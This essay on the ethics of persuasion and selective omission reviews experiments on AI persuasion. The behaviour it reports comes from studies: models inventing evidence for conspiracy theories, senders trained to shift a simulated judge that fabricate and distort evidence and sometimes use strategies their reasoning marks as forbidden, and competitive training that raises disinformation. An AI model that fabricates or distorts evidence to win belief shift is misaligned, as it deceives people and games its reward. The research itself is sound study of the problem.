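The writers discussed so far wanted to persuade their readers regardless of the evidence. An honest writer can also be tempted to leave something out. Suppose the investigator knows that one of the bridge's girders passed a strength test last summer. It is the only girder the council has ever replaced, so the result isn't evidence about the old ones. The investigator fears that residents will treat it as evidence about them anyway, and doesn't mention it.

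In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) uses the term "rational manipulation" for cases where a persuader deliberately omits an accurate fact in case her audience wrongly treats it as important evidence against her conclusion. She sincerely believes the conclusion and thinks the evidence justifies it, and the audience has no compelling reason to expect the omission. In Breakey's example, Anna doesn't mention certain facts about fetal development when discussing abortion with Bob, because she thinks he would wrongly take them as a reason to doubt her strongly pro-choice view.

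Anna is easy to defend. She gives Bob accurate and relevant reasons for something she believes, and he has chosen to discuss it with her. If she is right, he gains a true belief he might otherwise have missed. He can also read more about the subject elsewhere.

Breakey still thinks Anna wrongs Bob. He presumably wants to decide based on everything he would consider relevant, so he hasn't agreed to let her filter it. She also treats his reasoning as an obstacle, when she could have told him the facts and argued about what they prove. And his later decisions will depend on a judgement that was partly hers.

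The omission can also leave Bob less able to think about the subject later. He doesn't know the full case for his belief, so he may abandon it when someone else tells him the missing facts. If he finds out that Anna knew them all along, he may stop trusting her even when she is right. Residents who hear about the strong girder from the café owners could likewise stop trusting the rest of the investigator's leaflet.

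Breakey considers the objection that people accept jingles, perfume and attractive models in advertisements, none of which persuade by reason. He answers that people expect these and can step back to think. Stepping back doesn't help Bob, because Anna has interfered with the evidence he would think about. The reply that Bob should have done his own research fails for a similar reason, since he doesn't know anything is missing. We also don't excuse lies just because the victim could have checked them.

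The importance of true beliefs is a better defence. If the school bus will cross tomorrow and there is no time to explain the replaced girder, saving the children seems to matter more than giving residents every fact. Breakey allows that the consequences might justify rational manipulation in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes, but not in ordinary life.

He also points out that persuaders can be wrong and tend to overrate their own judgement. This seems the most serious objection to the investigator's silence. The investigator could mention the girder and then explain why it proves little. If residents would accept the explanation, the investigator doesn't need to leave the girder out. Silence helps only if they would still disagree after hearing the explanation, and in that case one of them may know something the investigator doesn't, such as that the council replaced six girders rather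 than one.

### How much a writer must disclose

Breakey doesn't require persuaders to search their memories for inconvenient facts, and he lets them put their best evidence first. They may omit what the audience already knows or what they lack space for, though lack of space is a weaker excuse in a long document or a series of leaflets. But hiding an inconvenient fact in the small print, so that people will miss it, counts as suppressing it.

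A writer with many readers can't address every reader's worry either. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is still possible if the writer knows typical readers would find a fact relevant and leaves it out because it might put them off. The investigator should therefore mention the strong girder if many residents would care about it, but needn't answer the one man who thinks the river's colour proves the bridge is sound.

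A short disclosure can correct much of the false impression that selective evidence creates. "Ten teams have studied the bridge, and we describe the five that found weakness" would bring an attentive resident back to even odds. It would be better to add what the other five found, because few people will do the calculation and real studies are seldom equally strong. If the five studies that found no weakness were much larger, even an exact count would make the writer's case look stronger than it is. A writer who commissioned a test should also say how often it fails sound bridges and whether a more accurate one was available.

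How much a writer owes readers depends partly on what they have reason to expect. Nobody expects a salesman, or a lawyer arguing in court, to volunteer opposing arguments. Breakey finds other roles less clear. Readers can still hope for a fair account of the evidence from a newspaper columnist with an obvious political slant. A patient may expect a doctor who recommends a treatment to mention anything the patient would want to know, and someone buying a car from a close friend may expect the same.

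Writers can influence these expectations. Residents who pick up a leaflet headed "The case for closing the bridge" know they are getting one side. If the same five studies appear under the heading "The facts about the bridge", the heading leads residents to expect all ten.

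## Whether true claims are easier to argue for

One-sided leaflets would do less harm if the side with the better evidence usually wrote the more convincing leaflet. Residents could read "The case for closing the bridge" and the café owners' reply, and generally end up believing the truth without checking any of the claims. Whether they would depends on the truth advantage of written argument, which is how much more convincing it is when used for true claims than for false ones.

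Aristotle thought that true claims are by nature easier to prove and more persuasive than false ones (1355a). John Milton relied on a similar idea in *Areopagitica* (1644), his pamphlet against the licensing of books. He asked who ever knew truth "put to the worse, in a free and open encounter", and thought it wrong to doubt truth's strength by licensing books.

John Stuart Mill also defended open discussion, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood. He thought truth's real advantage was that people keep rediscovering it until one rediscovery comes at a time when it can survive. That can take centuries, which is too long for residents who have to decide whether to cross a bridge this winter.

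### Asymmetric weapons

In the Slate Star Codex post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it is stronger in the hands of people who are right. Violence, emotional rhetoric and documentaries are symmetric weapons because they work equally well for anyone. For example, a health institute can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company paid for. If both hire good film-makers, Alexander expects the films to be equally convincing. In his view, people who rely on symmetric weapons can at best "win by coincidence".

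Alexander makes this claim only for debate under good conditions. Two people with opposing views must both choose to talk to each other. They must respect each other, accept that they may be wrong, and stick to an agreed subject, with nobody keeping score. He admits that such debate is slow and works only on people who argue in good faith and can follow the issues. A pundit's article written for the other side doesn't meet his conditions, and neither would the investigator's leaflet, so his argument leaves open whether true claims have any advantage in leaflets.

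### Why an advantage would matter morally

If true claims are easier to argue for, writers have a reason to prefer argument, since they might be wrong. Suppose 100 writers each try to convince one resident of a claim about a different bridge, and half of the claims are false. A frightening poster convinces 50% of residents whether or not its claim is true. An argument convinces 40% if its conclusion is true and 20% if it is false. A writer who feels sure of being right will be tempted to use a poster, since 50% is better than 40%. But if all the writers use posters, they produce 25 true beliefs and 25 false ones, doing as much harm as good. If they all argue, they produce 20 true beliefs and 10 false ones.

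This reason gets weaker as writers become more reliable. If 90 of the 100 were right, the posters would produce 45 true beliefs and 5 false ones, while the arguments would produce 36 true and 2 false. Anyone who thought a false belief was as bad as a true one is good would then choose the posters. An engineer who has measured the cracks can justify that choice more easily than a columnist with a hunch. But as Breakey points out, persuaders tend to overrate their own judgement, so many who think they are among the more reliable writers will be mistaken.

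Another advantage of argument is that both sides can agree to it in advance. Alexander tells a story about a psychiatrist whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. He is an important politician, so she can't safely force treatment on him. She proposes that they both take the same medication, and he agrees because he expects it to cure her. If argument favours whoever is right, two people who disagree can accept it for a similar reason, since each expects to win. If they agreed to use frightening posters instead, the side with the better designer would have the advantage, whether or not it was right.

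Readers also gain evidence from being convinced. A resident who starts at even odds and is convinced by an argument should, on the figures above, think the conclusion twice as likely to be true as false. If false arguments convinced her as often as true ones, she would learn nothing from being convinced, as Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* observes.

### When the wrong side has the easier argument

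In *Asymmetric Weapons*, Ravid credits Davis Kingsley with the warning that a method of persuasion can also favour the side that is wrong. Television advertising, for example, favours whoever has more money.

In Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander describes coming to suspect that argument itself sometimes has this fault. His example is his own changing opinion of minimum wages. At fifteen he thought they obviously helped the poor, because the poor needed money. At twenty he had learned from introductory economics that they destroy jobs. At twenty-five he had read studies suggesting that they might not, and at thirty he knew of large reviews that reached opposite conclusions. If the easy arguments mostly support one answer and the hard ones another, people who think a little more may move further from the truth before they get closer to it.

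In the bridge example, "It has carried lorries for ninety years" fits on one line and requires no knowledge of engineering, while the explanation of corrosion takes a paragraph. A resident who reads for ten seconds will probably find the one-line argument more convincing.

A person may also have a good reason without being able to state it, and so lose an argument to someone who is better at putting reasons into words. Many autistic people make repeated movements, such as flapping their hands, and can't say what this does for them. Alexander says it is easy to argue them into admitting they would be better off stopping, and that they end up hating the psychiatrists who persuade them. He mentions neurological theories that might explain why the movements help, but doesn't think it's reasonable to expect most people to know them.

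In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) use a formal model to show how much depends on people rejecting bad arguments. In the model, two debaters disagree about several yes-or-no propositions. With three propositions there are eight possible positions, one of which is true. Each argument rules out some positions. For example, "*p*, therefore *q*" rules out the two in which *p* is true and *q* is false, and a debater who held either position then moves to the nearest one remaining.

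A valid argument never eliminates the true position, so debaters who accept only valid arguments tend to get closer to the truth. If they sometimes accept an invalid one, they may eliminate the true position, and further argument can then lead them away from the truth. In long debates with such errors, some less argumentative strategies do better. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because its debaters can't take back a bad argument.

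### An AI that argues both sides

Experimenters can test whether true claims are easier to argue for by having the same persuader argue for true and false conclusions. Costello and colleagues ran four such studies with 3,996 American adults, including the participant whom GPT-4o convinced about chemtrails. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for the theory or against it. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, they let the AI invent evidence for either side. In Study 3, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

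| Study | AI system | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o with the truth constraint | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

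An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so an AI arguing for a theory was almost always arguing for something false. In Studies 1 and 2, it did about as well as an AI arguing against one, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. Participants in Study 1 rated the arguments for the theories slightly stronger than those against them (4.1 vs. 3.8 out of 5). OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference in Study 2, where the model argued for the theory 97% of the time.

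The truth constraint cut the rise in belief by almost two thirds and had no detectable effect on the fall. This was partly because the AI didn't try to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and often presented accurate information and argued against the theory instead. In those conversations, belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When the AI did argue for the theory, it raised belief only 64% as much as in Study 2. The constraint therefore gave truth an advantage by limiting the persuader, and nothing suggests that it made participants better at recognising falsehoods.

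The comparison between Studies 2 and 3 is less reliable than the comparisons within each study. Costello and colleagues recruited the two samples separately, and participants in Study 3 were about eleven years younger on average. They also did not preregister a separate plan for Study 3, so they treat its results as exploratory. Within Study 3, though, they randomly assigned which side each person heard, and the AI lowered belief more than twice as much as it raised it.

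Under the truth constraint, the AI still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, largely by paltering. It selected suspicious facts, omitted their context and combined true claims to imply something false. Falsehoods weren't essential even in Study 1, where the AI could use them. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, it raised belief by 10.7 points, not far below the overall average. A tester who removed every false sentence from a leaflet should expect it to lose some of its persuasive power, but far from all.

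The figures for false claims come from another AI system, which searched the web and scored each claim from 0 to 100, with scores below 40 counted as false. In earlier work, its verdicts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, but it may miss a mistake that many websites repeat. The truth constraint has a similar weakness, because an AI can follow it only by relying on its own idea of what is accurate. Where that idea is wrong, following it would preserve the error.

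Study 4 repeated the experiment with four models that were then among the most advanced. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when arguing for the theories and lowered it by 17 to 25 when arguing against them. Between 41% and 89% of their claims for the theories were false. Claude had the lowest rate of false claims of the three and raised belief the most, so making more false claims doesn't seem to have made a model more convincing. When instructed to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them and lowered belief by 14 points.

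### Large shifts, corrections and sharing

The averages in Study 1 don't show how often people changed their minds dramatically. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the participants who heard the case against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But the scale could explain some of the gap, because someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, and the average participant started at 55.

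Corrections had a large effect. After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably given them false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. In Study 4, people who had heard the case against their theory kept their new beliefs after a corrective conversation. True claims thus did better once someone examined both cases. But the participants heard the correction within minutes, from a source that had read the whole conversation. A resident who believes a false report of a collapse in the next valley may never meet anyone who knows that it didn't happen.

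Participants in Study 4 also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. The case for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each increased the proportion who would share a supportive post by about 9 points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini increased it by less.

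This is the clearest truth advantage in the four studies, apart from the one the truth constraint created. People may worry that spreading something false will hurt their reputations, and so repeat only what they feel safe defending. If they behave the same way outside the experiment, a false leaflet would convince its readers but spread less widely through the town. However, nobody in the study posted anything, because the researchers thought it would be unethical to have people spread conspiracy theories.

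### Removing the facts

The studies in which an AI argued both sides don't show what made the arguments work. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated this by removing possible causes one at a time. In two experiments, 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked to an AI that argued against it. Participants in the first experiment began with an average confidence of about 82 out of 100. The table gives the fall in belief in each condition. The effect size, *d*, is that fall divided by the average spread (standard deviation) of the ratings before and after.

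| Condition | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points) | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the AI tried to persuade, using reasons and evidence | 10.9 | 0.54 |
| Just-the-Facts | They instructed the AI to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 | 0.57 |
| Overt | They warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial | They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 | 0.59 |
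| Concise | They asked the AI for the shortest persuasive replies it could give | 13.8 | 0.65 |
| Abstracted Summary | They left participants' own evidence out of the statement to be rated | 13.3 | 0.66 |
| Belief-First Rating | They asked for the first rating before participants explained their evidence | 10.3 | 0.52 |
| No Facts | They instructed the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 0.22 |

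Only the No Facts condition differed clearly from the baseline. The AI in that condition still said that the theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking believers in a 9/11 conspiracy to think of the victims. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. In an analysis of the conversations, evidence and credible sources were associated with larger falls in belief, while rapport and storytelling were not. Most participants who explained what had persuaded them mentioned facts and logic.

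The second experiment tested whether conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue, by 11.8 after a single message written for that participant, and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject such as cats and dogs. Compared with the unrelated chat, the effect size was 0.88 for the dialogue and 0.69 for the single message (here the researchers divided by the spread of the initial ratings alone). A text can therefore achieve most of the reduction in belief that a conversation does, at least if its writer knows why the reader believes the theory.

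The Overt condition applied the disclosure test by telling people the AI's purpose in advance. This did not noticeably weaken the AI's arguments, so their effect didn't depend on participants mistaking it for a neutral source. However, the first experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss, because each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. The No Facts instruction removed evidence, sources and reasoning together, so we can't tell from the result which of them mattered most.

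### Apparent evidence

*Just the Facts* suggests that people respond to reasons. Even firm believers in conspiracy theories changed their minds when an AI gave them relevant evidence, and warmth and stories did little without it. But the AI argued only against conspiracy theories. When Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for them, invented evidence worked about as well as genuine evidence. For example, the AI in *Just the Facts* said that, according to an American government institute, steel reached temperatures of up to 1,000°C. A reader who can't look this up will find it equally impressive whether or not the institute reported it.

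Readers in these experiments responded to what looked like evidence. Evidence helps readers reach the truth when it is accurate, and they mostly rely on the writer to make sure it is. Residents who trust leaflet D will give its invented collapse as much weight as a real one.

The number of claims may also matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that persuaders who made more checkable claims were more persuasive, among both people and AI systems. An unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Checkable claims can go unchecked, so a writer who invents facts can produce them more easily. In *Just the Facts*, however, the Concise condition cut the number of claims by about a third with no detectable loss of persuasiveness, so adding claims may not always help.

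To change a reader's mind, facts also seem to need connecting to what the reader thinks. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run in the days after the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. A conversation with an AI lowered participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, while a plain list of the known facts lowered it by only about 1 point more than the chat. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on factual rebuttal and more on urging people not to draw conclusions yet. This appeal also gives people a reason to doubt a theory, and it is honest if the facts really are missing.

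### Readers who know something

Almost everyone in the conspiracy studies was unsure or mistaken about the theory, and the true side was nearly always the one denying it, so the results might reflect a difference between asserting and denying. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts. In the first experiment, 123 students each discussed five questions with an AI that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it.

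On the last question, the AI always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 76% of students when arguing for the truth and 82% when arguing for a falsehood, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of students with the right answer fell from 51% before these conversations to 47% afterwards.

But the researchers had deliberately chosen a last question that the student felt unsure about. Across their four experiments, persuaders did better with true claims only when people were very confident of their answer. Perhaps confident people look harder for mistakes in an argument against their answer, or know enough to find them. If so, true claims are more likely to have an advantage with retired steelworkers reading about girders than with residents who have never thought about rust, and the people who most need information about the bridge would be the least protected against false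 information.

Readers can also judge a source by its record if they learn how its earlier claims turned out. When Jones and colleagues showed people the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the AI that was always wrong was the more persuasive, at 48% against 38%. Residents could learn to distrust a writer whose warnings kept proving false, but most towns have too few bridges for residents to judge the writer this way.

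### A second advocate

An opponent can point out mistakes that readers would miss. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known scientific and technological subjects. Human judges chose which of two statements they believed, and about half began with a mistaken view of the general subject. Some then read a debate in which two copies of the same AI defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single AI that defended one statement, which might be the false one.

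| Experiment | Advocates | Correct judgements before | Correct judgements after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Two | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Two | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | One | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The judges who read the debates improved, while those who heard one advocate did not. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score was only moderately better than guessing. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19 in groups that started at nearly the same level. In that experiment, a single advocate often reinforced what judges already believed, correct or not. AI judges did not benefit consistently in Carro and colleagues' experiments,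 so the effect may depend on who is judging.

Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them. But the AI debaters defended whichever statement the researchers assigned them, and human judges still benefited. A hired writer might therefore do residents some good, as long as the café owners had hired one too. Neither writer has to care about the truth, because each has a motive to expose the other's false claims, and a real weakness in a case is usually easier to demonstrate than an invented one.

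These debates also gave both sides equal skill and equal space. In the town, the construction company might pay for ten leaflets and the café owners for one. If the company printed leaflet D, the owners would have to find out about the supposed collapse, call someone in the next valley, and reply to the same residents before they had made up their minds. The investigator could make this easier by sending the owners a draft and offering them the back page.

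## What optimising for persuasion does to honesty

Suppose the construction company chooses its leaflets as the tester does, only by how much they shift readers' beliefs. This favours whatever increases the shift, true or false, so false claims will become more common if they increase it themselves or tend to accompany something else that does.

Trying more drafts can make this worse. Suppose a company prints whichever draft scores highest, one draft in ten contains an invented accident, and those drafts always outscore honest ones. If the company writes one draft, it has a 10% chance of printing an invention. With n drafts the chance is 1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>, which is 72% for 12 drafts and 88% for 20. If inventions made no difference to the score, the chance would stay at 10% however many drafts the company tried. The damage to honesty therefore depends on whether falsehoods raise the score,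 which experiments with AI systems can measure.

### Banning falsehood or fining it

A company can limit the damage by banning false claims. The ban is a simple version of the floor, or minimum alignment score, that Wei and colleagues require of aligned persuasion. A text below the floor loses however persuasive it is. If the company instead deducts points for false claims, a sufficiently persuasive falsehood can still win. The table applies three possible deductions to the tester's four leaflets.

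| Leaflet | Belief shift | False claims | Score after a fine of 1 point per false claim | Score after a fine of 3 points per false claim | Score after a single fine of 4 points for any falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 12 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 8 |

D still wins if the fine is 1 point per false claim. If it is 3 points per false claim, B wins, as it would under a ban. D wins again under the single fine, because its second and third false claims add nothing to the penalty.

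Bans and fines work only if someone notices the false claims. If the company's fact-checker never calls anyone in the next valley, the contest will favour made-up claims about that valley.

### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

Wei and colleagues studied what happens when belief shift is almost the only thing that counts. They took records of 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913 and turned each trial into a game between two language models. One model, the sender, played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence. The other, the receiver, played the judge and couldn't see the list. The sender argued for three rounds, and after each round the receiver gave its probability of convicting. A neutral receiver started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

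Fabrications are relatively easy to count because any evidence not based on the fixed list is invented. In an open debate about immigration, a fact-checker would have to search far more sources.

The main senders were two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to give responses like those that earned a high reward. The reward was the receiver's final belief minus its initial belief, plus a small bonus for the correct format. The sender's standard instructions included "be honest about what you present", but the reward did not depend on honesty.

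After 100 training steps, the average belief shift against a stubborn receiver had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller sender and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.9. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

Another model checked each conversation for 42 strategies, of which Wei and colleagues class 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. Three misaligned strategies grew most: giving false information, distorting evidence that was on the list, and telling the receiver what to believe ("I urge you to update your belief"). By the end of training, nearly every game against a stubborn receiver contained false information, compared with 73% of games against a neutral one. The senders also made up more information in games they had not trained on, in which a seller described a house to a buyer or a nutritionist advised a patient.

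Honest methods were also associated with larger belief shifts. Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 conversations, adjusting for differences between cases, senders and instructions. False information, distortion and dictating beliefs were among the strategies most strongly associated with belief shift, but so were several aligned strategies, including logical appeal. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the senders could have received high rewards while being honest, and that the reward did not favour honesty.

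The receiver was itself a language model, so people might respond differently. "I urge you to update your belief" may work on a model trained to follow instructions but annoy a juror. There was also no defence lawyer to challenge the evidence, so a sender that invented six pieces of it ran no risk of exposure.

The list of aligned strategies is also broad enough to include time pressure and priming, which uses small cues that people often don't notice. A sender could therefore stay above the floor while influencing people in ways that many philosophers would call manipulative.

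### Inventing evidence without noticing

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a sender knows that a claim has no support and makes it anyway, and hallucination when the sender fails to recognise that the claim has no support. To find out which was happening, they asked the senders whether fabricated claims from the games were true.

One game concerned Francis Smith, who stood trial for murdering Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith in January 1804. Rumours of a ghost had alarmed the neighbourhood for weeks, and a relative had warned Millwood about his white clothes. One fabricated claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. The researchers asked about such claims either by putting a plain question about the evidence or by returning the sender to the middle of the trial, where the judge interrupted and demanded a truthful answer.

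Claims that the senders fabricated late in training were easier to recognise as false, which suggests that the senders had begun to fabricate more blatantly. Yet training also made the senders worse at recognising these same fabrications, and they made more mistakes mid-trial than when answering the plain question. Wei and colleagues conclude that both deception and hallucination contributed. The reward did not depend on truth, whether or not the senders could be said to intend anything.

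### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the senders which strategies they could and couldn't use. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the smaller sender and 14% for the larger. When they also trained the senders on 614 clean conversations, the reduction was between 16% and 45%. But much of this improvement disappeared once the researchers began rewarding the senders for shifting beliefs. Some senders correctly noted in their written reasoning which strategies were forbidden and then used them.

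Penalising the senders worked better. The researchers trained them for 200 steps, deducting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy that the checking model found.

| Preparation before the fines | Sender | Fall in misaligned strategies | Rise in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| Instructions only | Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Instructions and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 31.0% |
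| Instructions and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 48.5% |

The senders still became more persuasive, but much less than they did without fines. Clean examples from a stronger model seem to have helped them find honest strategies that worked.

The fines reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly in part because the researchers charged for each kind of strategy only once per game. After fabricating one claim, a sender could fabricate five more without another charge, as in leaflet D under the single fine.

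The researchers also trained senders to recognise fabrications. The senders became almost perfect at this but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Similarly, if only the score mattered, a tester would still print D after learning which of its claims were false.

### Competing for customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied similar pressure in markets. They had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two versions of each text. One form of training taught the models to produce the winning texts and to predict what the audience thought of both versions. The table shows how often an automated check found various faults before and after this training.

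| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

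El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, but the rise was from fewer than 2 posts in 100 to fewer than 5. Llama's posts became more accurate. Some of the inventions were small. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

Training hardly made Qwen's sales pitches more successful, with a gain of about half a percentage point against the untrained version. The number of misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13 across 1,024 products, but an increase that small may mean little.

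The improvement in Llama's sales pitches carried over to real people, who chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and other demographics instead of biography, misrepresentation and populism again rose on average. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. These results support a weaker conclusion than Wei and colleagues' do. Competing for approval often made the texts somewhat less honest, but how much depended on the model, the task and the audience. El and Zou also point out that real users may know enough to penalise fabrications.

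### Persuading people about politics

The best evidence about people comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. An AI system checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

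| Change | Added persuasive effect (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training | 1.6 | Rose among models with the same later training |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 | Accurate claims fell by 12.5 percentage points |
| Instructions to emphasise facts and evidence | 2.3 | Accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
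| Selecting the reply with the highest predicted persuasive effect, in open models | 2.3 | Accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points |

The last change repeats the tester's contest at every turn of a conversation. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would shift opinion. From 12 or 20 candidate replies, it then picked the one it predicted would shift opinion most. Training open models to imitate successful conversations had the opposite result. Their claims became 4.9 percentage points more accurate, with no detectable gain in persuasiveness.

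Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across the experiments. The AI made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%. A participant would therefore receive roughly 16 accurate claims instead of 5, but also about 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1.

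The models seem to have become more persuasive by making more claims, and less accurate as a by-product. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, making more inaccurate claims didn't predict greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

This seems to conflict with the Old Bailey results, where false information accompanied larger belief shifts. The results may differ because a prosecutor with a short list of evidence soon runs out of true things to say, so inventing evidence is the easiest way to add more. A model discussing housing policy has far more facts to draw on. If this explanation is right, optimising for persuasion will threaten honesty most where little true evidence supports the claim. For example, the tester would be most tempted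 to print D if the engineers had found only one cracked girder.

### How little personalisation added

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 across all the methods they tried, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each person. They gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some conditions trained the models on details such as age and party. Telling the model to recast arguments in the audience's moral terms worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

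In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans either neutral texts or personalised GPT-4 arguments on ten political issues. The arguments changed attitudes no more than the neutral texts did. The study didn't compare GPT-4 with and without personalisation, so it can't isolate the effect of personalisation.

The researchers' main question was which stage of training makes a model persuasive. They first trained a small model on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests to persuade. Training it next on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage, which taught it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance.

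Hackenburg and colleagues had found that selecting replies worked but imitation didn't. The two teams used different methods and data, and Dalmiere and colleagues didn't preregister their study, so the results don't establish that either kind of training is always better. Dalmiere and colleagues measured attitudes rather than accuracy, but their study shows that optimising for persuasion can fail to make a model more persuasive.

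### More claims than a reader can check

Hackenburg and a partly different team next tested AI against skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI's opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations, but their persuasiveness didn't improve detectably.

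The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage and did no better than the debaters who had practised.

AI also beat professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. The researchers had told the AI to use concrete facts to explain what donations achieve.

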